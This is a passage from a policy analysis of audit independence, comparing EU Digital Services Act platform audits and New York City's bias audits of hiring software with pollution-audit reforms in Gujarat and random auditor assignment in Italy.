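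Emissions tests have much clearer pass marks than DSA audits, but testing stations were still lenient. This casts doubt on the view that vague criteria are the main problem. Clearer rules may not be enough when clients can easily leave and the authorities seldom catch lenient inspectors.

In other ways, the comparison overstates the risk that platforms will switch to lenient auditors. A driver can try another garage the same afternoon, while a platform must publish its audit report and normally waits a year for the next one. An inspection station has thousands of small customers and little public reputation, whereas journalists and regulators read the reports that platform auditors sign. The DSA market also has only a handful of firms, so the pressure that the study measured should be weaker there, though it could grow if more firms enter. On the other hand, each DSA client is worth far more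 to its auditor than one driver is to a garage.

Neither study can show why X left FTI Consulting. Together they make it more plausible that clients who choose their own examiner will switch when a bad result would be damaging and another examiner is available. They also suggest that the two changes so far are a poor guide to what will happen once the market has more firms and a longer record.

### What would settle the question

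Few platforms have had a reason to leave their auditors. In the first round, only X received negative conclusions on its systemic risk duties, so even if every platform with such a conclusion had dropped its auditor, there would have been only one change. The low number of changes therefore doesn't show whether platforms tend to replace auditors who are strict about expensive duties. They may have a strong tendency to do so, or they may have none and X may have changed auditors over an unrelated dispute.

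Platforms' first appointments of auditors may be better evidence of auditor shopping than later changes. According to KPMG, six more platforms became subject to audit for 2024–25. Any that appointed an auditor after the first reports came out in late 2024 could read how each firm had treated other platforms. If platforms with weak age checks avoided FTI Consulting while otherwise similar platforms did not, that would be evidence of shopping. Six platforms are too few for a reliable conclusion, but the number will grow as the Commission designates more services.

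The most direct evidence would be the rival bids, which are not public. If X compared FTI Consulting's proposal with BDO's and chose BDO's because it involved less testing at a similar price, leniency would be a likely motive. Price would be enough to explain the choice if BDO offered the same work for much less. In X's published version of the BDO report, BDO's contract is replaced by the word "confidential".

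Data on fees would help too, if it came with the hours worked and any other services the firm sold to the platform. A low fee could mean efficient work or a shallow audit, and the hours would help distinguish the two. The other services would show how much business the auditor risked losing by being strict.

Written reasons for each change of auditor, from both the platform and the departing auditor, would rule out some innocent explanations. The case against X would largely collapse if FTI Consulting had resigned or declined to bid, but would be much stronger if X had ended the relationship after a dispute about Article 28(1) or 34(2). If the two accounts conflicted, the Commission would know where to investigate.

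A follow-up to the fine may offer a natural comparison between two auditors. According to the European Commission, X has committed to improving the search features and response times of its advertising archive and to giving eligible researchers free access to public data. An independent external audit will assess the changes. These commitments are more specific than a requirement for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" risk measures, so two competent firms should have less room to disagree about whether X has met them. If X's ordinary DSA auditor passed the archive and the external auditor failed it on the same evidence, it would be difficult to attribute the difference to vague law.

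## Do favourable audits reflect real compliance?

Audit results alone can't show whether platforms do only what their auditors ask, because that claim is about the platforms' conduct. A platform may behave well even if its auditor is lenient, or cause harm even after passing a strict audit. Audits can be compared with actual conduct to some extent using the European Commission's investigations of several platforms that file DSA audits, and research on the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software.

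### DSA results in the first two rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 23 reports that platforms had published by December 2025. Two newly designated services, Temu and XNXX, had not yet published theirs. As a DSA auditor, KPMG has an interest in showing that audits work, but anyone can check its counts against the public reports.

| | First round | Second round |
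|---|---|---|
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 16 of 19 | 19 of 23 |

In the second round, Stripchat received a positive overall opinion and Snapchat a "positive with comments". Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, because the Commission was investigating them on so many points.

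The overall opinions hardly moved because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If a platform has 60 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it has only about a 2% chance of failing none (0.94⁶⁰). For that chance to reach 50%, the failure rate for each duty would have to drop to just over 1%. The separate conclusions are therefore the better guide to whether anything changed.

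The fall in negative conclusions could mean that platforms behave better, but it could also mean that auditors issue more disclaimers, which decline to reach a conclusion. KPMG's percentages add up to 100 in both rounds, so they seem to leave out disclaimers. For example, an auditor might reach 100 conclusions on a platform, 11 of them negative. If the platform changes nothing but the auditor issues disclaimers on five of those 11 duties the next year, six of the remaining 95 conclusions are negative. The negative share then falls from 11% to 6%, as in the table. Part of the improvement in X's results after it changed auditors came from disclaimers replacing negative conclusions.

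The mix of platforms also changed. Four of the 23 were new, including Stripchat, which received only positive conclusions. If KPMG gave every platform equal weight, leaving out Stripchat would lower the second-round figure from 79% to 78%.

Wikipedia moved the other way, from no negative conclusions in the first round to 23% in the second, the highest share of any platform, although it kept the same auditor. Part of the increase may come from how conclusions were counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article, so one failure could count several times.

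### Where the results improved and where they got worse

The results for individual duties are more informative than the totals.

| Duty | Negative, first round | Negative, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Explain recommender systems and offer choices (Arts. 27 and 38) | 13–25% | 0% |
| Avoid manipulative design (Art. 25(1)) | 26% | 5% |
| Give users reasons for moderation decisions (Art. 17(1)) | 26% | 5% |
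| Tell people what became of their notice (Art. 16(5)) | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to trusted flaggers (Art. 22(1)) | 0% | 23% |
| Stop processing notices from people who misuse the system (Art. 23(2)) | 15% | 25% |

The share of platforms that auditors failed on Article 16(5) almost tripled, so auditors are unlikely to have simply become more lenient. The increase for trusted flaggers has a simpler explanation, since regulators had appointed few of them in the first year and auditors had little to test.

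The table is still consistent with more selective leniency. Auditors may have stayed strict about late or missing messages, which platforms can fix cheaply, and been more lenient about product design. The results for recommender systems give some reason to suspect this. No platform failed, yet KPMG reports that many still said too little about how their systems weight different factors. Article 27(2) requires platforms to explain the relative importance of the main factors, so some auditors may have written a comment where they could have found a breach. But KPMG also found that platforms had begun to disclose what the factors are, which many had not done properly before.

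In at least one area, platforms did more than the law requires. The DSA bans only profiled ads for minors, but several platforms stopped showing minors any ads. That may also be the easiest way to be sure of passing an audit, but it is still a real change in conduct.

The Commission prompted some other changes. According to KPMG, TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded people for using its Lite app, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive personal data, both after questions from the Commission. A later favourable audit of these companies would record an improvement that the regulator brought about.

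Critics care most about the systemic risk duties, where the evidence of improvement is mostly about paperwork. KPMG says most platforms now have a general framework for assessing risks, but many fail to assess new features properly or to link their safeguards to anything measurable. Only 32% of platforms received a plain positive conclusion on carrying out the risk assessment, while 45% received comments, 5% failed and 18% got no conclusion. The related duty to keep the supporting documents is easier to check, and 87% passed it without comment.

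### The Commission's findings compared with the auditors'

The Commission has its own investigators and can demand internal documents, so its findings provide a partial check on the auditors. The table compares some of the main findings it had announced by the end of 2025 with auditors' conclusions about the same duties. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the platform may respond to before the Commission decides.

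| Platform and duty | Commission | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| X, researchers' access to public data | Breach, December 2025 | FTI Consulting passed X in 2024; BDO gave no conclusion in 2025 |
| X, advertising archive | Breach, December 2025 | FTI Consulting passed X with some comments; BDO gave no conclusion |
| X, manipulative design | Breach, December 2025 | FTI Consulting failed X, but for lacking a process to find such design; BDO gave no conclusion |
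| AliExpress, systemic risk duties | Preliminary finding, June 2025 | KPMG gave no conclusion in 2024 |
| Facebook, manipulative design | Preliminary finding, October 2025 | EY gave no conclusion in 2024 |
| TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, researchers' access | Preliminary findings, October 2025 | No auditor reached a negative conclusion in 2025 |

Most entries in the right-hand column are disclaimers. On researchers' access, auditors gave no conclusion in 24% of the second-round reports, and KPMG explains that investigations kept auditors from judging several social media platforms. Auditors avoid judging duties under investigation, and the Commission makes findings only on duties it has investigated, so the two seldom judge the same conduct. This removes the cases that would best show whether a favourable audit can be trusted.

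There is no final ruling on TikTok's advertising archive to compare with the audit either. KPMG staff write in Compact that TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments, including clearer labels on paid content and an archive with more information about each ad.

X's first audit is the main exception, because FTI Consulting did judge the duties under investigation. FTI could have known that X's compliance on researchers' access and the advertising archive was in doubt, because the Commission had announced in July 2024, before the audited year ended, that it considered X in breach of both duties. Even on manipulative design, FTI only partly agreed with the Commission, since X could have set up the process FTI demanded and still kept its misleading checkmark.

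These cases show that an auditor's pass can be wrong, but not how often. The Commission investigates platforms and duties it has reason to suspect, and nobody re-examines the hundreds of passes that arouse no suspicion. If 5% of passes were wrong and the Commission investigated only those, every comparison would show a conflict even though 95% of passes were right. The conflicts at X are also poor evidence of leniency, because FTI Consulting was the stricter of X's two auditors. FTI may instead have used the wrong tests or lacked documents that the Commission had.

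Stripchat may be a clearer test. In May 2025, the Commission opened formal proceedings against Stripchat and three other pornography sites over the protection of minors. Stripchat's auditor nonetheless reached a positive conclusion on every duty. The auditor will have missed the service's main risk if the Commission finally decides that Stripchat broke the rules during the audited year. If the Commission clears Stripchat, the audit report will look better than the disclaimers other firms issued.

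### What New York City asks of hiring software

New York's rules are a useful comparison because they specify how to calculate bias but set no passing score. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city about the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

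The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. It then divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate, which gives the impact ratio. Suppose a tool sends these applicants to interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 120 | 60 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 60 | 27 | 45% | 0.90 |
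| Black | 40 | 14 | 35% | 0.70 |

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The ratio for Black applicants in this example would be below 0.8. Local Law 144 still lets the employer keep using the tool, because the law requires only that the employer publish the ratio. One of the city's own worked examples has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Other laws still ban discrimination, but the bias audit doesn't have to determine whether the tool breaks them.

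Even with a fixed formula, employers and auditors have much to decide. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what other evidence it collects or how it interprets the results. An employer may also leave out some of its historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice.

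A job seeker who finds no sign of bias on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer's hiring tool is fair. The employer may have published no audit, the audit may have measured too little, or the auditor may have been lenient. These problems need different remedies, because a stricter auditor can't help if the employer never hires one, and a more independent auditor will get the same result if the formula measures the wrong thing.

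### Missing audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample included disproportionately many employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

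A larger search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for each combination of tool and job position as one audit. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published any.

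These low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Under the city's final rule, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different obligations. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and the CV and interview 30% each, needs an audit, while one that gives each a third doesn't. If neither posts a report, an outsider can't tell which one broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

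Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* describes a lawyer whose clients had set audits aside after the final rule narrowed the definition in April 2023. The clients said people were sufficiently involved in the decisions. That may be true of some of them, but the law gives a rejected applicant no formal way to challenge that claim.

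Some employers appear to have paid for an audit and then hidden it. Wright and colleagues cite a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), in which several auditors described clients who declined to post their results even though their tools were covered. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

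An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad result. Fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would be useful evidence for the applicant's lawyer. A fine is also unlikely. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found no enforcement actions as of September 2024.

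In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported that the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The city mostly waits for complaints, so it has little to act on when they don't get through.

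According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city responded to the state audit by saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and citing limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and gains from stronger enforcement.

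### Audits that measure too little

Even an honest auditor who follows the rules exactly can miss a biased tool. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor must count how many people in each group score above the median, but few employers use the median as their cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women are in the top half. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men and six are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate that ratio.

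Pooling data can also hide a bad result. An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from many users of the same tool, but if it has used the tool before, it must contribute its own data. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, a ratio of 0.6. At the other companies in the pool, it selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The combined ratio is 0.96, and the first company can post it. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in an employer's audit was its own.

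The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and selection rate and explain the exclusion. The rule is statistically sound because a single selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. In another of the City of New York's worked examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789 for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17, and if it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. But the rule repeatedly removes the same small groups. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous applicants.

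Missing data are a wider problem, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. The auditor reports the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the calculation. At least some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues studied, and in several, the applicants left out far outnumbered those included.

The researchers calculated how much missing race data could change the ratio. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 50 Black applicants, or 40%, and the highest rate for any group is 45%. The published ratio is 40% divided by 45%, or 0.89. Another 30 applicants did not state their race. If all 30 were Black, the true ratio could be as low as 0.56 if the tool rejected them all (20 of 80 selected), or as high as 1.39 if it selected them all (50 of 80).

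On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure is 28% if the missing applicants belong to each group in the same proportions as the known ones. These figures show how many of the favourable ratios depend on people the auditor couldn't classify, but they aren't estimates of how many tools are biased.

The law also doesn't cover disability or age, and it treats the tool separately from the people and other software around it. An employer could pass every calculation and still reject older applicants at a higher rate. This would be minimal compliance, and the employer wouldn't need a lenient auditor to achieve it, because the law requires so little.

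### Signs of lenient auditors

Some of the published audits are so weak that it seems unlikely a careful firm would have signed them. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that scored made-up applicants with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so they will show roughly equal results however biased the real tool is. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. One firm awarded "passes" on various standards even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it gave a fail.

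Auditors can also change a result by choosing the comparison group. The rule requires dividing by the highest selection rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 60%, a large group 50% and a third group 45%. The third group's ratio is 0.75 against the small group, but 0.90 if the auditor sets the small group aside and uses the large one. The auditor may have a good statistical reason for doing so, but it moves the third group from below the four-fifths line to above it.

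Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts about how auditors work. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some also sold advice and considered this compatible with independence, while others thought an auditor should give no advice at all. The researchers also heard of employers that had let another department do the audit. The city's final rule doesn't allow that, since an auditor may not have an employment relationship with the employer.

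The interviews show how easily an auditor could favour a client. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so thin that a dishonest firm could pick rows "that would give stellar results". The same auditor said they would never do this, and the study doesn't document a case of it. Another described clients who were "frugal" with data until the first results looked bad and then handed over everything. The full data set may give a truer picture, but releasing it only after a bad result gives the client a second chance at a good one.

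Wright and colleagues collected 386 published impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. In the team's companion study, however, auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Lenient auditing could explain the difference, but so could employers' habit of posting only good results. The auditors' remarks about unpublished reports favour the second explanation, since a report that the client wants to hide suggests that the auditor was not very lenient.

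Gerchick and colleagues, who covered more audits and used a later cut-off date, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because Wright and colleagues had about 30 ratios per report, of which about 2.3% were low. If low ratios were spread at random, about half of the reports would contain at least one. In any case, many auditors did report results that their clients can't have welcomed.

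There is little evidence of opinion shopping either. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 and could match 13 of them with a report for 2024. Almost all of these had the same auditor in both years. The employers or vendors behind the other 12 may have stopped using or selling the tool, let the audit lapse, or posted the 2024 report where the researchers didn't find it.

New York is a weak test of opinion shopping, though, because employers have easier ways to avoid a bad result. They can decide that the law doesn't cover their tool, or leave the report unpublished and accept a small risk of a fine. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum impact ratio for a tool to be lawful, so a lenient auditor is less useful to an employer than to a platform, whose auditor judges whether it complied with the DSA. Lenient auditors would become more useful to employers if the city enforced the law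 strictly or set a pass mark.

The Comptroller's review comes closest to a second opinion on the auditors. The city had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The 17 potential violations don't mean that more than half the companies broke the law, because some companies may account for several and the city has not agreed to investigate them all. But they do show that the city's check was too superficial to catch a lenient auditor.

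Of the three problems, the best supported is that audits measure too little, since the gaps are visible in the rule and the published reports. Few employers publish audits, but it is unclear how many of the others are breaking the law. Some audits look lenient or careless, but no study shows that employers chose their auditors for that reason. To find out, a researcher could give two auditors the same complete set of applicant data and compare which rows, groups and thresholds each one used.

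### Whether hiring has changed

Evidence that the tools had become fairer would be a better sign of real compliance than a full set of reports. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare the 2023 audits with those for 2024, but some auditors used data from the same period twice, while others added new data or replaced the old. The reports also often omit the tool's version. If a ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor may have improved the tool, or the auditor may have used data on different applicants.

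Columbia News Service found that Local Law 144 had led some New York employers to avoid automated tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Whether this helps applicants depends on how fairly people screen them instead, and the law doesn't require bias audits of human decisions.

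## Does it help if someone else picks and pays the auditor?

Under both the DSA and New York City's hiring law, the audited company picks and pays its auditor, so neither law provides evidence of how auditors behave when someone else does. A better test is to take the choice away from some companies, leave it with others and compare the reports. Four economists did this with pollution audits in India, and Italy later stopped letting its mayors choose their auditors.

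### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required many of its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

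Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Despite these strict rules, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out.

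The economists studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a package of four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- **A flat fee from a central pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever it reported, and the plant paid it nothing.
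- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** Judged by the back-checks, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old rules. The table shows how many readings for particles in boiler smoke fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

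| Readings just under the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although, judging by the table, some auditors seem to have kept inventing convenient figures.

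Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at the other plants. The improvement therefore came from the firms' incentives, not just from better auditors joining the scheme. This supports the view that auditors soften reports to please clients, not only that clients pick the most generous of several honest auditors.

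About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

The way the regulator penalizes violations probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity over 70% of the time. For readings up to 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports thus changed conduct mainly where plants had reason to fear a penalty. By the same logic, a stricter DSA audit would change little on duties that the Commission rarely enforces.

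### Which change did the work?

The economists introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't isolate each one's effect. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If the regulator raised the fee but checked nothing, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If it checked readings but let plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. If it assigned auditors but set the fee below the cost of the work, auditors would still have a reason to invent readings.

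Two findings give some evidence about the separate effects, though neither comes from random variation. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that engineers might check their work there too. Both findings suggest that checking an auditor's work helps even if the client still picks the auditor.

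Back-checks worked in Gujarat because engineers could measure the concentration of particles in smoke. If an auditor records 140 milligrams per cubic metre and an engineer soon afterwards records 300, the regulator has good reason to suspect the auditor. But when FTI Consulting rejected self-declared ages at X and BDO accepted them, no measurement could have shown which firm was right. In cases like this, a bonus for accuracy would reward auditors for agreeing with whoever did the back-check.

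The method could still work for the measurable parts of a DSA audit, such as how long a platform takes to answer complaints or whether a feed setting lasts. Random assignment is easier to transfer to these audits because it removes the auditor's reward for leniency whether a duty is vague or clear.

### Random assignment in Italy

Italy changed how towns get their auditors without adding Gujarat's back-checks or bonuses. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who review a town's budget. A 2011 reform replaced that choice with a random draw, and each town switched when its auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched.

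Before the reform, 57% of auditors were reappointed for a second term and 31% lived in the town they audited. After it, both figures fell to about 1% or less. Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this by collecting more property tax, not by cutting spending.

The effects were stronger in towns where the previous auditor was in a first term, and could still get a second, than in towns where the auditor was already in a second term. This difference is what we would expect if auditors soften reports to keep clients, although Vannutelli calls the evidence suggestive. The reform also added almost 14,000 new auditors to the pool, so it did more than change the incentives of existing auditors.

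Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors conflict of interest*, studied the same reform and found that towns' reported finances got worse, which they interpret as a sign of more truthful accounts. The effect came largely from towns with low social capital (weak trust and civic engagement), where some signs of fraud based on Benford's law also became less common. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many genuine sets of figures (about 30% of the numbers start with 1). Invented figures often break this pattern.

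Both studies conclude that the random draw helped, but one finds that surpluses rose and the other that they fell, perhaps because their samples or measures differ. Neither had a measure of a town's true finances comparable to the Gujarat engineers' readings. A regulator that began to assign DSA auditors would face the same difficulty, because a doubling in the share of negative conclusions could mean that the auditors had become stricter or that the platforms had become worse.

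### A regulator that appoints or approves the auditor

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can call for a "skilled person's report" when it investigates a possible breach or wants to understand a service's risks. It either nominates the expert or approves one the platform recommends. Terzis and colleagues point out that the Act says little about the expert's independence and leaves much to Ofcom's judgement. Ofcom planned to reserve these reports for more serious cases, so they do not replace a yearly audit of every large platform.

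Having a regulator approve the platform's choice of auditor is a weaker safeguard than having the regulator appoint one. In the earlier example with four honest auditors, a platform that should fail has a 16% chance of passing with a random auditor and a 50% chance if it can foresee the verdicts and choose freely. If it must instead propose two of the four, and the regulator picks one of them at random, the platform proposes the two most lenient. The most lenient has a 50% chance of passing it, and the second has a 12% chance, since it passes the platform only if at least two of the four would. The platform's overall chance is the average, about 31%, so this arrangement removes a little over half of what the platform gains from free choice.

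EU law already has a precedent for regulators appointing auditors. Under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, the European Commission can appoint outside auditors to help with its inspections.

**Political control.** A regulator that picks the auditor can pick one likely to give the answer it wants. In the UK, Ofcom needs a skilled person's report before it can order a service to scan private messages for images of child abuse. Experts disagree about whether such scanning can work safely in encrypted services, so the choice of expert could largely decide what the report recommends. In the EU, researchers who met in November 2025 discussed the political pressure surrounding the national regulators, known as Digital Services Coordinators, according to HIIG's *DSA Research Network’s Circle of Friends* (2026).

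A random draw reduces this danger, because officials decide who is on the list but not who audits whom. Gujarat approved such a system in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the experiment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that makes the draw so that neither auditors nor officials can influence it. India's national government issued rules in August 2025 that also assign registered environmental auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and poor transparency could still undermine the credibility of India's auditors.

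Clients may also regain the right to choose their auditor. In December 2019, large Italian towns negotiated with the national government and regained the power to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

Assigning auditors by lottery requires enough qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. If one of those three had recently sold related advice to a platform, the conflict-of-interest rules would leave only two in the draw.

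A randomly drawn auditor may also know less about the client. Vannutelli found that the Italian reform worked better where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests a trade-off between an auditor's independence and knowledge. But in small towns, most of the improvement came from newcomers who had never audited a town. They had as much general accounting experience as the existing auditors, which was apparently enough to review a small town's budget but might not be enough to test a recommender system.

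Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. The auditor could then recover its initial costs without having to please the client to be reappointed.

### Pooled fees

In a pooled system, platforms pay into a common fund and the fund pays the auditors. The platforms still pay for the audits, as the DSA requires, but no platform can reward its auditor for a mild report or bargain the fee so low that the auditor has to skip tests.

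The Gujarat experiment tested pooling only as part of the package, but research on credit ratings offers some separate evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The comparison is not an experiment, but a credit rating requires judgement, so it is more like an audit of a vague duty than a smoke reading is.

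The fund's managers must set the right fee. Gujarat's flat fee was almost twice the market price because the market price didn't cover the work. Textile factories are similar enough for one fee to suit most of them, but Facebook and a hotel-booking site need very different audits. Too low a fee would produce thin audits, and too high a fee would pay the auditor for work it could skip unless someone checks.

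Pooling fees also does little if the platform still chooses the auditor. The fund would pay the auditor, but the auditor would still keep its client by being lenient.

### Compulsory rotation

A limit shorter than the DSA's ten years would reduce what an audit firm loses by being strict. In the earlier example, where a lenient auditor had a 90% chance of renewal each year and a strict one 50%, strictness cost the firm about 4.5 years of further work. Under a three-year cap, only two renewals are possible:

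- lenient auditor: 0.9 + 0.9² = 1.71 years
- strict auditor: 0.5 + 0.5² = 0.75 years

A strict auditor now loses about one year of work, or €96,000 in profit. If exposure still costs €3 million, leniency pays only when the chance of exposure is below about 3%, compared with 15% under the ten-year cap.

A short limit makes audits more expensive, though. The firm in the example would need both renewals just to recover its loss on the first audit, so it would have to charge more at the start.

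Gujarat's experience suggests that rotating auditors is not enough. Its old rules limited plants to three years with the same auditor, but auditors still reported falsely on a large scale. A plant that had to change auditor could hire another lenient one. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, supported compulsory rotation when Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out of the Act.

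Rotation can even help a company get rid of a strict auditor. If every platform had to change auditors every three years, a platform could replace a strict firm without arousing suspicion. It could still drop its auditor after one year, as X did with FTI Consulting.

A fixed term would solve that problem. If the law required platforms to keep an auditor for three years and then change, X couldn't have left FTI Consulting after the first report. But a platform that chose a lenient firm would also keep it for three years. Fixed terms therefore work best when someone other than the audited company appoints the auditor, as in Italy.

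### Public reasons for a change of auditor

The least burdensome reform would require a platform that changes auditor to publish its reasons and let the departing auditor publish an account too. These statements could expose a dispute over a particular finding. After the first round of DSA audits, the requirement would have applied only to X and AliExpress.

No study has tested this rule on platform audits, and its effect would probably be modest. A platform can always give cost or "a regular tender" as its reason for changing auditors. An audit firm that hopes for work from other platforms may not want to describe a dispute with a former client. The rule would also miss leniency that occurs without a change of auditor.

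If the Commission asked platforms for reasons only when they changed auditor, it could encourage them to keep a lenient firm. It could avoid this by also requiring them to explain each reappointment and name the other firms they had considered.

### Licences and inspections

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a private non-profit body, the PCAOB, decides who may audit US public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The companies still hire their own auditors. A similar body for platform audits could license auditors, recheck a sample of their work and withdraw the licences of those that repeatedly overlooked problems.

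Licensing auditors does little if nobody checks their work. Gujarat certified its auditors and could decertify them, but it seldom checked their readings. According to Duflo and colleagues, US experience suggests that even a market with a few large firms can't be relied on for accurate reports without regulatory oversight.

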